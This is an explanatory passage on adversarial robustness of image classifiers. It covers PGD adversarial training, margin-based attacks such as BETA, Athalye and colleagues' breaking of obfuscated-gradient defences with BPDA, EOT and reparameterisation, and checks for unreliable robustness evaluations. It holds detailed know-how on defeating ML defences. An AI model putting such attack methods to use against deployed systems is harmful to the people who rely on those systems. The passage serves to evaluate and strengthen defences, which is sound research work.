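They also noted that ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, but argued that training will practically never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of Danskin's theorem that covers such points, but it requires the worst possible perturbation. With any other, the computed gradient may be zero, which stops training. For example, suppose the loss is xδ, where x is the weight. At x = 0.5, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, which gives a gradient of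 1, but an attack stuck at δ = 0 gives a gradient of 0, so the weight never changes.

Mądry and colleagues showed that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training. The method can't work unless this happens, but the loss would also fall if the network learned to keep PGD from finding the examples that fool it. Similarly, their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network resisted FGSM almost completely but had no resistance to PGD. The better evidence for PGD training is that the networks also resisted attacks they had not trained on.

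### Should the attacker and the trainer use the same loss?

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticise the min-max objective itself. It is a zero-sum game because the attacker maximises the same quantity that the trainer minimises. Ideally, that quantity would measure whether the predicted label is wrong. But this is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient, and both use cross-entropy instead.

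Using cross-entropy in place of classification error is sound for the trainer, because a loss below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees the right label. But a high loss doesn't guarantee the attacker a wrong label. With ten classes, the true class can still have the highest probability at slightly more than 0.1, which gives a loss of almost 2.3. A loss between 0.69 and 2.3 can therefore occur with either a right or a wrong label.

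Cevher's slides illustrate the problem in an example with four classes, the first of which is correct. One perturbation gives the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), and another gives (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25). Only the first perturbation causes a mistake, but its cross-entropy loss is 0.71, lower than the other's 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the second and report failure. This is also a problem for the first-order conjecture, because even if PGD always found the highest cross-entropy in the box, it could miss an adversarial example.

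Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise a margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class. An adversarial example exists in the box exactly when the largest margin over all wrong classes is positive, and the point that attains this margin is then one. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The trainer then minimises cross-entropy at that perturbation. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per image. Each search is still approximate, so, as with PGD, the guarantee depends on the attack finding the true maximum.

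BETA is an effective attack. On nine highly robust CIFAR-10 models, its 30-step results were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's. Robey and colleagues also trained a network on ten-step PGD examples and kept the version that scored best during training. It had 45.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 43.6% under ten-step BETA. Both attacks use only gradients, so changing the loss lowered accuracy in a way that PGD's extra steps did not. BETA wasn't always stronger, since the version from the end of training had 39.5% accuracy under PGD and 40.2% under BETA. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had tried a margin attack that was also slightly weaker than PGD.

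Training on BETA examples changed less than one might expect:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images, best version | Ten-step PGD, best version | Ten-step PGD, end of training | APGD, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 46.7% | 39.9% | 44.4% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.3% |

APGD is a refined version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The BETA-trained and PGD-trained networks reached about the same peak robustness. Later in training, robustness on test images barely fell with BETA but fell by almost seven points with PGD, a problem known as robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the wrong attack loss causes robust overfitting. If the wrong loss also kept PGD-trained networks from being more robust, correcting it should have raised peak robustness too.

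They also claim that using cross-entropy for the attacker "voids all guarantees" on the trained classifier. This seems too strong, because an exact maximum below ln 2 still proves that the box contains no adversarial example. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an average loss of 0.0218 on its PGD-altered training images, so at most about 3% of those images can have had a loss above ln 2. The mismatch between the losses can therefore matter on few of that network's training images. It remains uncertain whether PGD found the maximum, and why so much of the robustness failed to carry over to test images. The objection is stronger when the loss stays between ln 2 (about 0.69) and 2.3. The narrower network's average loss, 1.11, was in this range.

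### What theorists have proved since

For linear classifiers the inner problem has an exact solution, so the outer problem can be studied on its own. With labels of +1 and −1 and weights w, the worst-case logistic loss on one example is

ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The attacker's best move costs the classifier exactly ε‖w‖₁, which is the effect of FGSM's signed step. Each absolute value has a kink at zero, as in Cevher's counterexample.

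*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) analyses gradient descent on this loss when some linear classifier labels every point of every box correctly. It proves that, with any constant step size, the weights approach the direction that leaves the widest margin around the boxes. Earlier work required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the dimension. Convergence is slow, at a rate of ln ln t / ln t after t steps, which is 0.19 at a million steps and 0.15 at a billion. The classifier can become robust much sooner, because it only needs to get every box on the correct side of the decision boundary.

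Feng and Paudice also proved that the worst-case loss can rise infinitely often during training. Their example has one large input value and very many tiny ones, each smaller than ε. The attacker can reverse the tiny values, so the best classifier ignores them. Gradient descent keeps overshooting zero on those weights, and the small errors add up. For any number of steps, they could construct a dataset of this kind on which the loss is still above a fixed level at the end, whatever the step size. In ordinary training of the same model, the loss eventually falls at every step. So in the linear case, adversarial training does produce a robust classifier even though some updates raise the worst-case loss, but there is no general limit on how long that takes.

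Results for neural networks are more restricted. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora proved that the PGD attack converges during the training of two-layer networks, and bounded the number of training steps needed when the data are linearly separable. Their attacker maximises a flipped version of the loss, which is a lower bound on the error instead of an upper bound. This supports Robey and colleagues' view that the attacker and the network should use different losses, but the proof doesn't cover standard PGD training. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) gives a convergence guarantee for attacks that optimise the input of a very wide network, but that network has random weights, whereas in PGD training the attack has to work on a network that has been trained against it.

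Other proofs assume the lazy regime, where the network is so wide that training barely moves its weights. This makes the mathematics manageable, but *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Wang and colleagues that networks trained in this regime remain vulnerable to attack. A theory of why PGD training works on real networks will probably have to account for large changes in the weights.

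## What are obfuscated gradients, and how did they make seven defences look strong?

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined defences against adversarial examples from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They counted thirteen papers on such defences and tested the nine that claimed resistance to white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine looked strong only because their gradients were useless to an attacker. Once the researchers found usable gradients, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part.

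### Masking that comes with the design

Athalye and colleagues define obfuscated gradients as a special case of gradient masking, in which the defence's design makes the masking unavoidable. Masking can also arise in training, when a network of ordinary differentiable layers learns weights that make its gradients point the wrong way. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which resisted FGSM but not PGD, is probably an example, since nothing in its design hides the gradient.

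If a defence masks gradients by design, an attacker can read its description, find the operation responsible and work around it. This approach doesn't work when the network has learned to mask its gradients, because there is no such operation to replace.

A designer can obfuscate gradients without meaning to, although the word suggests intent. Some of the nine papers presented the lack of a usable gradient as an advantage, while in others it was a side effect. In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues answered the objection that this was "just gradient masking" by pointing out that seven of the nine defences had relied on it. That answer doesn't separate the two concepts, since obfuscated gradients are by definition a kind of gradient masking, but it shows that researchers who knew masking was a weak defence often failed to recognise it in their own work.

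Gradients can become obfuscated in three ways:

- A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect, because the defence includes an operation without a useful derivative or because of a numerical fault.
- A stochastic gradient varies from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices.
- A vanishing or exploding gradient has passed through so many stages of computation that it is too small or too large to use.

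Several of the defences combine more than one of these.

### Shattered gradients

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones before passing the image to the network. Goodfellow was one of the co-authors. He had earlier blamed adversarial examples on networks behaving too linearly, and the encoding was an attempt to break that linearity. With l levels, entry k of the code for a pixel value x is

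τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it is greater than 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. The code for 0.69 is the same, but 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The encoding is a staircase, with a slope of zero between tenths and an undefined slope at each tenth. Backpropagation multiplies the network's gradient with respect to the code by this slope, so the pixel's gradient is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

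Adversarial examples can still exist. With ε = 0.031, an attacker can raise a value of 0.69 to 0.721, which turns on the seventh entry. The attacker can only move a value of 0.66 within the range 0.629 to 0.691, so its code stays the same. But with ten levels, more than half of all possible values are close enough to a jump for an attacker to change their code.

Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient attacks wouldn't work, so they designed an attack that searches over the codes instead of the pixels. Under this attack, a network with the encoding but no adversarial training kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. When they also used seven steps of the attack in training, accuracy rose to about 80%, compared with 50% for the best earlier result they cited.

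To get a usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker first runs the image through the real defence, which gives the true loss. For the backward pass, the attacker replaces the troublesome operation with a similar one that has a useful slope. For thermometer encoding they used

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

At x = 0.66, the first six entries of τ̂ are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and the other four are zero. Rounding every entry up to a whole number gives back the thermometer code. (The published formula rounds down, apparently by mistake, since that would turn all ten entries into zeros.) The first six entries each rise with slope 1 as the pixel value rises, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the network's gradients for those six entries. If these are 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.4, the sum is 0.9, and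 PGD raises the pixel value.

This gradient is only approximate. For instance, it ignores the seventh entry, which is the one that changes if the pixel value passes 0.7. BPDA therefore often needs more steps than ordinary gradient descent, but the errors matter less over many steps. Also using the smooth version in the forward pass made the attack on thermometer encoding many times less effective, presumably because the attacker was then trying to fool a different network.

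BPDA reduced the accuracy of the network without adversarial training to 1% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. For the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% figure using the original attack, then reduced accuracy to 30% with BPDA. PGD training without the encoding keeps accuracy at about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training. The network had learned to resist the examples that attack could find, but BPDA found others.

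The original results already contained a warning. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary PGD-trained network reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, whereas direct attack reduced it only to 80%. The attacker with less information did better, as with the FGSM-trained network that Papernot and colleagues tested.

BPDA is even simpler when a defence only cleans up the image before classifying it. The defended classifier is then f(g(x)), where g is the clean-up step and f is the original classifier. Since g is meant to change the image very little, g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1. The attacker then computes the gradient of f at the cleaned image and uses it to alter the uncleaned one. Researchers had already used this shortcut, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks containing operations without a useful derivative.

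*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five clean-up steps on ImageNet photographs. One reduces each pixel value to 3 bits, leaving eight possible levels. If the levels are evenly spaced, a pixel value of 0.60 rounds to 0.57. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.57 and uses it to change the original 0.60. The same method works on JPEG compression, another of the five.

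Guo and colleagues had more faith in two other steps. Total variance minimisation drops a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the simplest image that fits the rest. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a database of a million small patches of unaltered photographs, and can choose at random among the closest matches. Both use operations that are hard to differentiate, which Guo and colleagues considered a strength. They criticised adversarial training because "an adversarially trained network is differentiable" and so open to the standard attacks. That is true, but PGD training is supposed to make a network resist those attacks even when they have a good gradient to follow.

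Their strongest defences kept over 60% accuracy under the smallest perturbation they considered. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by combining BPDA with averaging over the random choices. They also made the classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance for every image they attacked.

A paper by Ma and colleagues, the only one of the seven about detecting adversarial examples, shows that a gradient can be misleading even when it exists. Their detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which depends on the distances r₁ to rₖ from an image to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of unaltered images. They measure these distances between the network's internal responses to the images:

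LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]

If the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the LID is about 1.4. If they are at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 19. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial examples tended to have much higher LIDs than ordinary images, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart.

They also tried to evade the detector by looking for adversarial examples with a low LID, and never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the image's neighbours changing as the image moves. The gradient is calculated from the current neighbours, so following it doesn't reliably lower the LID.

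Athalye and colleagues attacked the original classifier without trying to evade the detector. They made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, which reduced its accuracy to 2% at ε = 0.015. The detector accepted 97% of these examples as ordinary images, compared with 98% of real test images. A high LID may therefore be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property of adversarial examples in general. Athalye and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues told them the method was never intended as a defence. They tested it anyway because readers might naturally want to use it as one.

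### Stochastic gradients

Random choices cause a different problem for the attacker, because the gradient from one run may not suit the next. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method, SAP, that switches off randomly chosen units in a trained network each time it classifies an image. In every layer, SAP makes a fixed number of draws, with each unit's chance of selection proportional to the size of its output. Units that are never drawn output zero, and SAP scales up the others so that each unit's average output stays the same. If a unit accounts for 10% of a layer's total output and SAP makes ten draws, its chance of being drawn at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. When it is drawn, SAP multiplies its output by 1/0.65, or about 1.54.

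The gradient from a single run depends on which units were randomly kept. If a pixel's gradient is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of +0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, a single run gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging ten runs gives the right sign about 62% of the time, and averaging a hundred gives it about 84% of the time.

This is the idea behind expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye had introduced with other co-authors in 2017. The attacker raises the average loss over the defence's random choices instead of the loss in one run. If t stands for a random transformation of the image, the method relies on the identity

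∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by running the defence several times at each step. This also works when the randomness is inside the network, as in SAP.

Athalye and colleagues write that Dhillon and colleagues evaluated SAP only with single-step attacks. But the March 2018 version of the SAP paper also reports a multi-step attack that averages ten gradients at each step. When this attack could change each pixel by up to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, SAP kept 76.7% accuracy, compared with 31.0% for the same network without pruning.

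But adversarial examples made on the unpruned network did more damage, reducing SAP's accuracy to 50.8%. Dhillon and colleagues explained that attacks on SAP itself are noisier and take more computation. They were probably right, but this also means the 76.7% mostly reflects how hard the gradient was to estimate.

Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten gradients per step, and reduced accuracy to 9% at about the same limit (ε = 0.015) and to 0% at ε = 0.031. They used a different network, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but two other differences probably matter more. The first is that the attack in the SAP paper took only four steps, whereas Athalye and colleagues generally used at least 100. If each step has a 62% chance of moving a pixel the right way, four steps move it the right way overall only about half the time. Over a hundred steps, the right moves will almost always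 outnumber the wrong ones.

The second difference is that SAP's calculations divide by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode until Athalye and colleagues corrected the problem. The fault probably comes from the scaling step, which divides each output that is kept by its probability of being kept. SAP therefore had shattered gradients as well as random ones.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, applied the randomness to the image instead. Their defence resizes a 299 × 299 photograph to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position on a 331 × 331 background of zeros, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points on the networks they tested. Combined with a form of adversarial training, it came second among 107 teams in a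 2017 defence competition. The same adversarially trained model without the randomisation ranked 56th.

An attacker who ignores the randomisation does badly. One strong attack reduced a standard ImageNet network's accuracy to 0%, but resizing and padding the same images raised it to 96.9%. Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and optimised against a fixed set of patterns. The most effective of these attacks left accuracy at 32.8%. The researchers accepted that an attack on all the patterns at once would be stronger, but called it "computationally impossible".

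EOT draws a few new patterns at every step instead of using all 12,528 at once, much as ordinary training uses a small batch of images for each update. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. With EOT, accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031.

A random defence may give different answers for the same image, so the result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues tried counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Even under this strict rule, accuracy was 0% for resizing and padding, and below 10% for SAP. Noise-based defences have remained popular, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that their robustness often still comes from obfuscated gradients.

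### Gradients that vanish or explode

Some defences run a long computation before they classify the image. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed purifying an image with PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel value from the values before it. They had found that PixelCNN assigns much lower probability to adversarial examples than to ordinary images. PixelDefend goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance, which is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale for CIFAR-10. It then passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

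Each replacement depends on earlier ones, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so backpropagation through the whole process must pass through thousands of PixelCNN evaluations. In a simple chain of 3,072 stages, a gradient that shrank by 1% at each stage would end at less than a ten-trillionth of its original size, and one that grew by 1% at each stage would end at about 19 trillion times its original size.

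Song and colleagues tried a multi-step attack on a differentiable version of the full process, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged. It took about ten hours for 100 images. They gave this as one of three reasons for believing that adversarial examples for PixelDefend were hard to find. The others were that gradient descent works badly on PixelCNN's probabilities and that an attacker must fool two separately trained models. But an attack that returns every image unchanged hasn't searched the box, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether the box contains adversarial examples.

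Long attack times are weak evidence of robustness too. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. Song and colleagues did invite attacks, though, and promised to release their code.

BPDA avoids the long chain by running the purification on the forward pass and using an approximation of it on the backward pass. PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier kept 46% accuracy in the original tests at ε = 8/255, and BPDA reduced this to 9% at about the same limit. Song and colleagues had reported 70% when they combined PixelDefend with a classifier trained on FGSM examples. Athalye and colleagues combined PixelDefend with a PGD-trained classifier instead, and found the combination no more robust than the classifier alone.

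*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image G(z). To classify an image x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. The search uses many steps of gradient descent from several random starts. Samangouei and colleagues hoped that the generator could reproduce ordinary digits but not adversarial changes to them. They also listed as an advantage that the search loop would make white-box gradient attacks difficult.

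The white-box attack in their paper differentiated through all the steps of the search and could change the image by any amount, yet it fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. An attack without a limit should always succeed, because it can turn one digit into another, so Athalye and colleagues suspected that the gradients were broken.

They handle long loops by reparameterisation, or a change of variable. The attacker searches over z, the generator's input, and so considers only images that the generator can produce. If the defence finds the closest generated image perfectly, it leaves such an image unchanged, so the attacker never has to differentiate through the defence's search.

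In a toy version with two pixels, the generator can only produce images with two equal values, and the classifier labels an image "bright" when their sum is above 0.9. The defence turns the image (0.42, 0.44) into (0.43, 0.43), which has a sum of 0.86 and so isn't labelled bright. The attacker raises z until the generator gives (0.46, 0.46). This image is within 0.04 of the original at each pixel, and the defence doesn't change it, but its sum is 0.92, so the classifier labels it bright.

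For Defense-GAN, the attacker minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original, and the second is low when the classifier misclassifies that image. The constant c sets the balance between them. Each gradient passes through the generator only once. Athalye and colleagues found an adversarial example this way for every digit they attacked, with changes less than 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network.

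These examples would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but they didn't defeat the real one. Its search is approximate, so even when the generator can produce an image exactly, the search often returns a slightly different one, and that small change spoils the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA on the real defence and reduced its accuracy to 55%. The remaining robustness seems to come from errors in the search rather than from the principle behind the defence, and a better attack might remove it. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues suggested Defense-GAN as a challenge for other researchers.

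### The nine defences together

The table compares the robust accuracy that the defences' own papers reported with the accuracy Athalye and colleagues measured. For the two defences with an ℓ2 limit, it gives the limit as the root-mean-square change per pixel.

| Defence | Source of obfuscation | Dataset and limit | Original result | Result of Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Staircase function | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 50%; 80% with adversarial training | 0%; 30% with adversarial training |
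| Input transformations | Non-differentiable steps and random choices | ImageNet, ℓ2 of 0.005 | Over 60% | 0% |
| LID detector | Changing neighbours | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | No successful adaptive attack | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random choices and a numerical fault | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 76.7% at about half this ε | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random choices | ImageNet, ε = 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
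| PixelDefend | Long computation | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long computation | MNIST, ℓ2 of 0.005 | At least 70%, with no limit | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The results in the last two columns often come from different networks, so small differences mean little. Athalye and colleagues count thermometer encoding among the six complete failures, even though the adversarially trained version kept 30% accuracy, because adversarial training alone keeps more than that.

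The robustness claimed for PGD training held up. The trained model was still 47% accurate under Athalye and colleagues' attack, slightly above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured. Athalye and colleagues also noted that training against ℓ∞ changes gave only limited protection against other kinds of change.

The claim Na and colleagues made for cascade adversarial training also held up, but it was modest. The method generates multi-step adversarial examples on one network and adds them to the training data of a second, which otherwise trains on single-step examples that take less computation. It also penalises the second network for treating an image and its altered version differently. Its accuracy under attack was around 15% at ε = 0.015, where PGD training keeps over 70%. The claim held up because Na and colleagues had already run a strong attack and reported the poor result.

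The designers of the broken defences had some say in how the results were presented. Athalye and colleagues showed them the attacks beforehand and thanked several of them for discussions. Guo and colleagues replied that their defence might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. They had tested a "gray-box" attacker, who knows the network's weights but is unaware of the transformation, and an attack that uses the transformation doesn't contradict those results. But they had also argued that a complex, non-differentiable and random transformation would make attacks difficult even for someone who knew it, and the attack is evidence against that claim.

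The talk also dealt with two objections to the attacks. The first was that some defences have several parts, and Athalye and colleagues had broken each part separately. They conceded this, but replied that a combination of weak defences is usually weak too, unless there is a reason to think each covers the others' weaknesses. The second was that they hadn't usually tested the defences in combination with adversarial training. They conceded this too, and said the combination was sometimes worse than adversarial training alone. Asked whether they had got the attacks right, they answered, "It's possible we didn't," but said they had first reproduced the original results with the original attacks, and had published their code so that others could check it.

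*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined SABRE, a defence accepted at a major security conference that year, and traced its masked gradients to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%. SABRE's designers responded by adding a new component, which also had a bug, and changing one more line brought robust accuracy below that of the baseline.

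A faulty attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that the code for a 2024 attack let some changes reach 160/255, twenty times the intended limit of 8/255. With the limit enforced, the defence kept some of its robustness.

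## How can one tell whether measured robustness is real?

A measured robust accuracy of 60% can come from either a robust classifier or a broken attack. Comparing several attacks often shows which, because a broken attack can do worse than one that should be weaker. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that anyone can look for without knowing how a defence works.

### Five warning signs

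The most basic sign that measured robustness isn't real is that a one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than a multi-step one such as PGD. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it should end at a higher loss than FGSM. If it doesn't, it has probably got stuck. Suppose the loss rises slightly as one pixel value increases by 0.01, then dips, then climbs to a high peak at 0.1. With ε = 0.1, FGSM jumps to the high peak, but PGD with steps of 0.01 never gets past the first small one.

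Black-box attacks shouldn't beat white-box attacks either, since a white-box attacker can use them too. When they do, the measured robustness may not be real. This happened with the FGSM-trained network of Papernot and colleagues, thermometer encoding and SAP, and in each case the figures were in the original paper.

When there is no limit on the changes, accuracy should fall to 0%. The original white-box attack on Defense-GAN failed this check.

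PGD should find adversarial examples more reliably than random guessing. To check this, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the allowed perturbation range around an image. This is a very weak attack because the effects of random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out. If it finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, the gradient is probably not useful for attacking that image.

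Finally, a larger ε should help the attacker. The box for ε = 16/255 contains the box for 8/255, so it has all of the smaller box's adversarial examples and usually many more. If doubling ε hardly raises the success rate, the attack isn't using the larger box.

Any of these signs is good evidence that an attack is failing, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it works. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of gradient masking. They count it in favour of PGD training that Mądry and colleagues had already run all of these checks on their own networks.

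### A defence that passes every check

Other researchers began using the list as a pass-or-fail test. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that do so, and show that a defence can pass while relying on obfuscated gradients. Their example is parametric noise injection (PNI), a 2019 method whose designers had reported none of the five signs. PNI adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs every time the network runs. During adversarial training, the network learns how much noise to add.

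Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise. At ε = 4/255, the network without noise had 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and five versions with noise had between 55.1% and 63.4%. When the researchers repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 gradients at each step, the noisy networks' accuracy fell to between 42.6% and 48.0%. The noise had made the networks less robust, even though their accuracy under ordinary PGD was 4 to 12 points higher.

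The checks probably missed this because the noise weakens the gradient without destroying it. One of the noisy networks had 72.7% accuracy under FGSM and 60.4% under PGD, so the multi-step attack was still stronger, as it should be. Comparing the two attacks couldn't reveal that the noise had weakened both. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checks, but concede that this may not catch every case.

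### Would the attack have found anything?

Uesato and colleagues use the term "obscurity" for the gap between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss an attack reaches. This gap can mislead anyone who compares defences. Suppose defence A has a true worst-case loss of 1.0 and the attack reaches 0.9, while defence B has a true worst-case loss of 3.0 and the attack reaches only 0.5. B is far worse, but it gets the better score because the attack reaches a lower loss. Researchers who try many designs and keep the best-scoring ones may therefore select designs whose adversarial examples are merely hard to find.

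Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the model had any, which is often easier to answer than whether any exist. For example, even a perfect attack on a substitute model might not fool the model being tested, so the attack's failure is weak evidence of robustness.

Where gradients were missing or unhelpful, Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates the gradient from values of the loss alone. It picks a random direction v, with every entry +1 or −1, and compares the loss a short distance c either way:

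g = v · [L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)] / 2c

It then averages g over many random directions. Suppose the loss is 3x₁ − x₂. For v = (1, 1), the fraction equals 2, so g = (2, 2). For v = (1, −1), it equals 4, so g = (4, −4). The average is (3, −1), the exact gradient. An image with thousands of pixel values needs many more directions.

Because SPSA uses a finite step c, it can detect changes that don't show up in the true gradient. With ten-level thermometer encoding, the gradient at a pixel value of 0.69 is zero, but SPSA with c = 0.02 compares the loss at 0.67 and 0.71, which lie on either side of the jump at 0.7.

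Uesato and colleagues found that a network defended with JPEG compression kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 against adversarial examples made on the undefended network. Attacking the complete system with SPSA reduced this to 0%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to about 10%. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced it to 9% with BPDA, a quite different attack, and the similar figures make both PixelDefend results more believable.

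Song and colleagues also proposed detecting adversarial examples with PixelCNN, the model behind PixelDefend. At a setting that wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary images, the detector caught 99.7% of the adversarial images made by PGD. Uesato and colleagues then changed the attack's loss to favour images to which PixelCNN assigns high probability, and the detector caught none of the resulting images.

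PGD training held up much better. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive", but one would expect it if the gradient is sound. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check, in which a model trained with extra unlabelled images had 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. SPSA used 8,192 random directions at each of 40 steps in that check, so it is far too slow to replace PGD in training.

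One can also test an attack on a case where the answer is known. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a way to turn a defended network into a two-class classifier for which every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the limit. An attack passes if it finds one at least 95% of the time. The attack in one published evaluation succeeded 4% of the time. A failing attack can be simple to fix. For one defence, an attack reached 100% after the researchers froze certain layers properly and raised the PGD steps from 20 to 75. Some weak attacks also pass, so passing doesn't prove that an attack is good enough.

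Software can look for some of the causes. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) includes a check for gradients that are zero or impossible to compute, and another that compares the loss at random points near the image.

### Why plain PGD can fail

PGD sometimes fails even when nothing in a defence's design blocks the gradient. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blame the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

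The curved loss on which FGSM failed earlier, δ − 20δ², also shows the problem with a fixed step size. Its peak is a gain of 0.0125, at δ = 0.025. PGD with steps of 0.04 goes from 0 to 0.04, where the slope is negative, so it returns to 0 and repeats the cycle. Its best gain is 0.008, however many steps it takes. If the attacker halves the step size and continues from 0.04, the next point is 0.02, where the gain is 0.012. Two more halvings reach the peak. Croce and Hein found that starting with tiny steps didn't give better results.

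The cross-entropy loss causes trouble when a network is overconfident. The last layer gives each class a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose an image has logits (2, 0), with the true class first. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is

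∇ₓL = p₂ · (∇ₓz₂ − ∇ₓz₁)

where z₁ and z₂ are the logits and p₂ is the probability of the wrong class. The part in brackets is the direction in which the wrong class gains on the true one. The factor p₂, here 0.12, only changes the gradient's length.

Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 doesn't change any image's label, so the network has exactly the same adversarial examples. But this image's logits are now (200, 0), and p₂ is e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use can't represent anything so small, so the computer stores a zero. The gradient is then zero, and PGD doesn't change the image. A tiny nonzero gradient would still work, because PGD uses only the gradient's signs.

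A CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues had a gradient of zero for almost every pixel value, which made PGD ineffective. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

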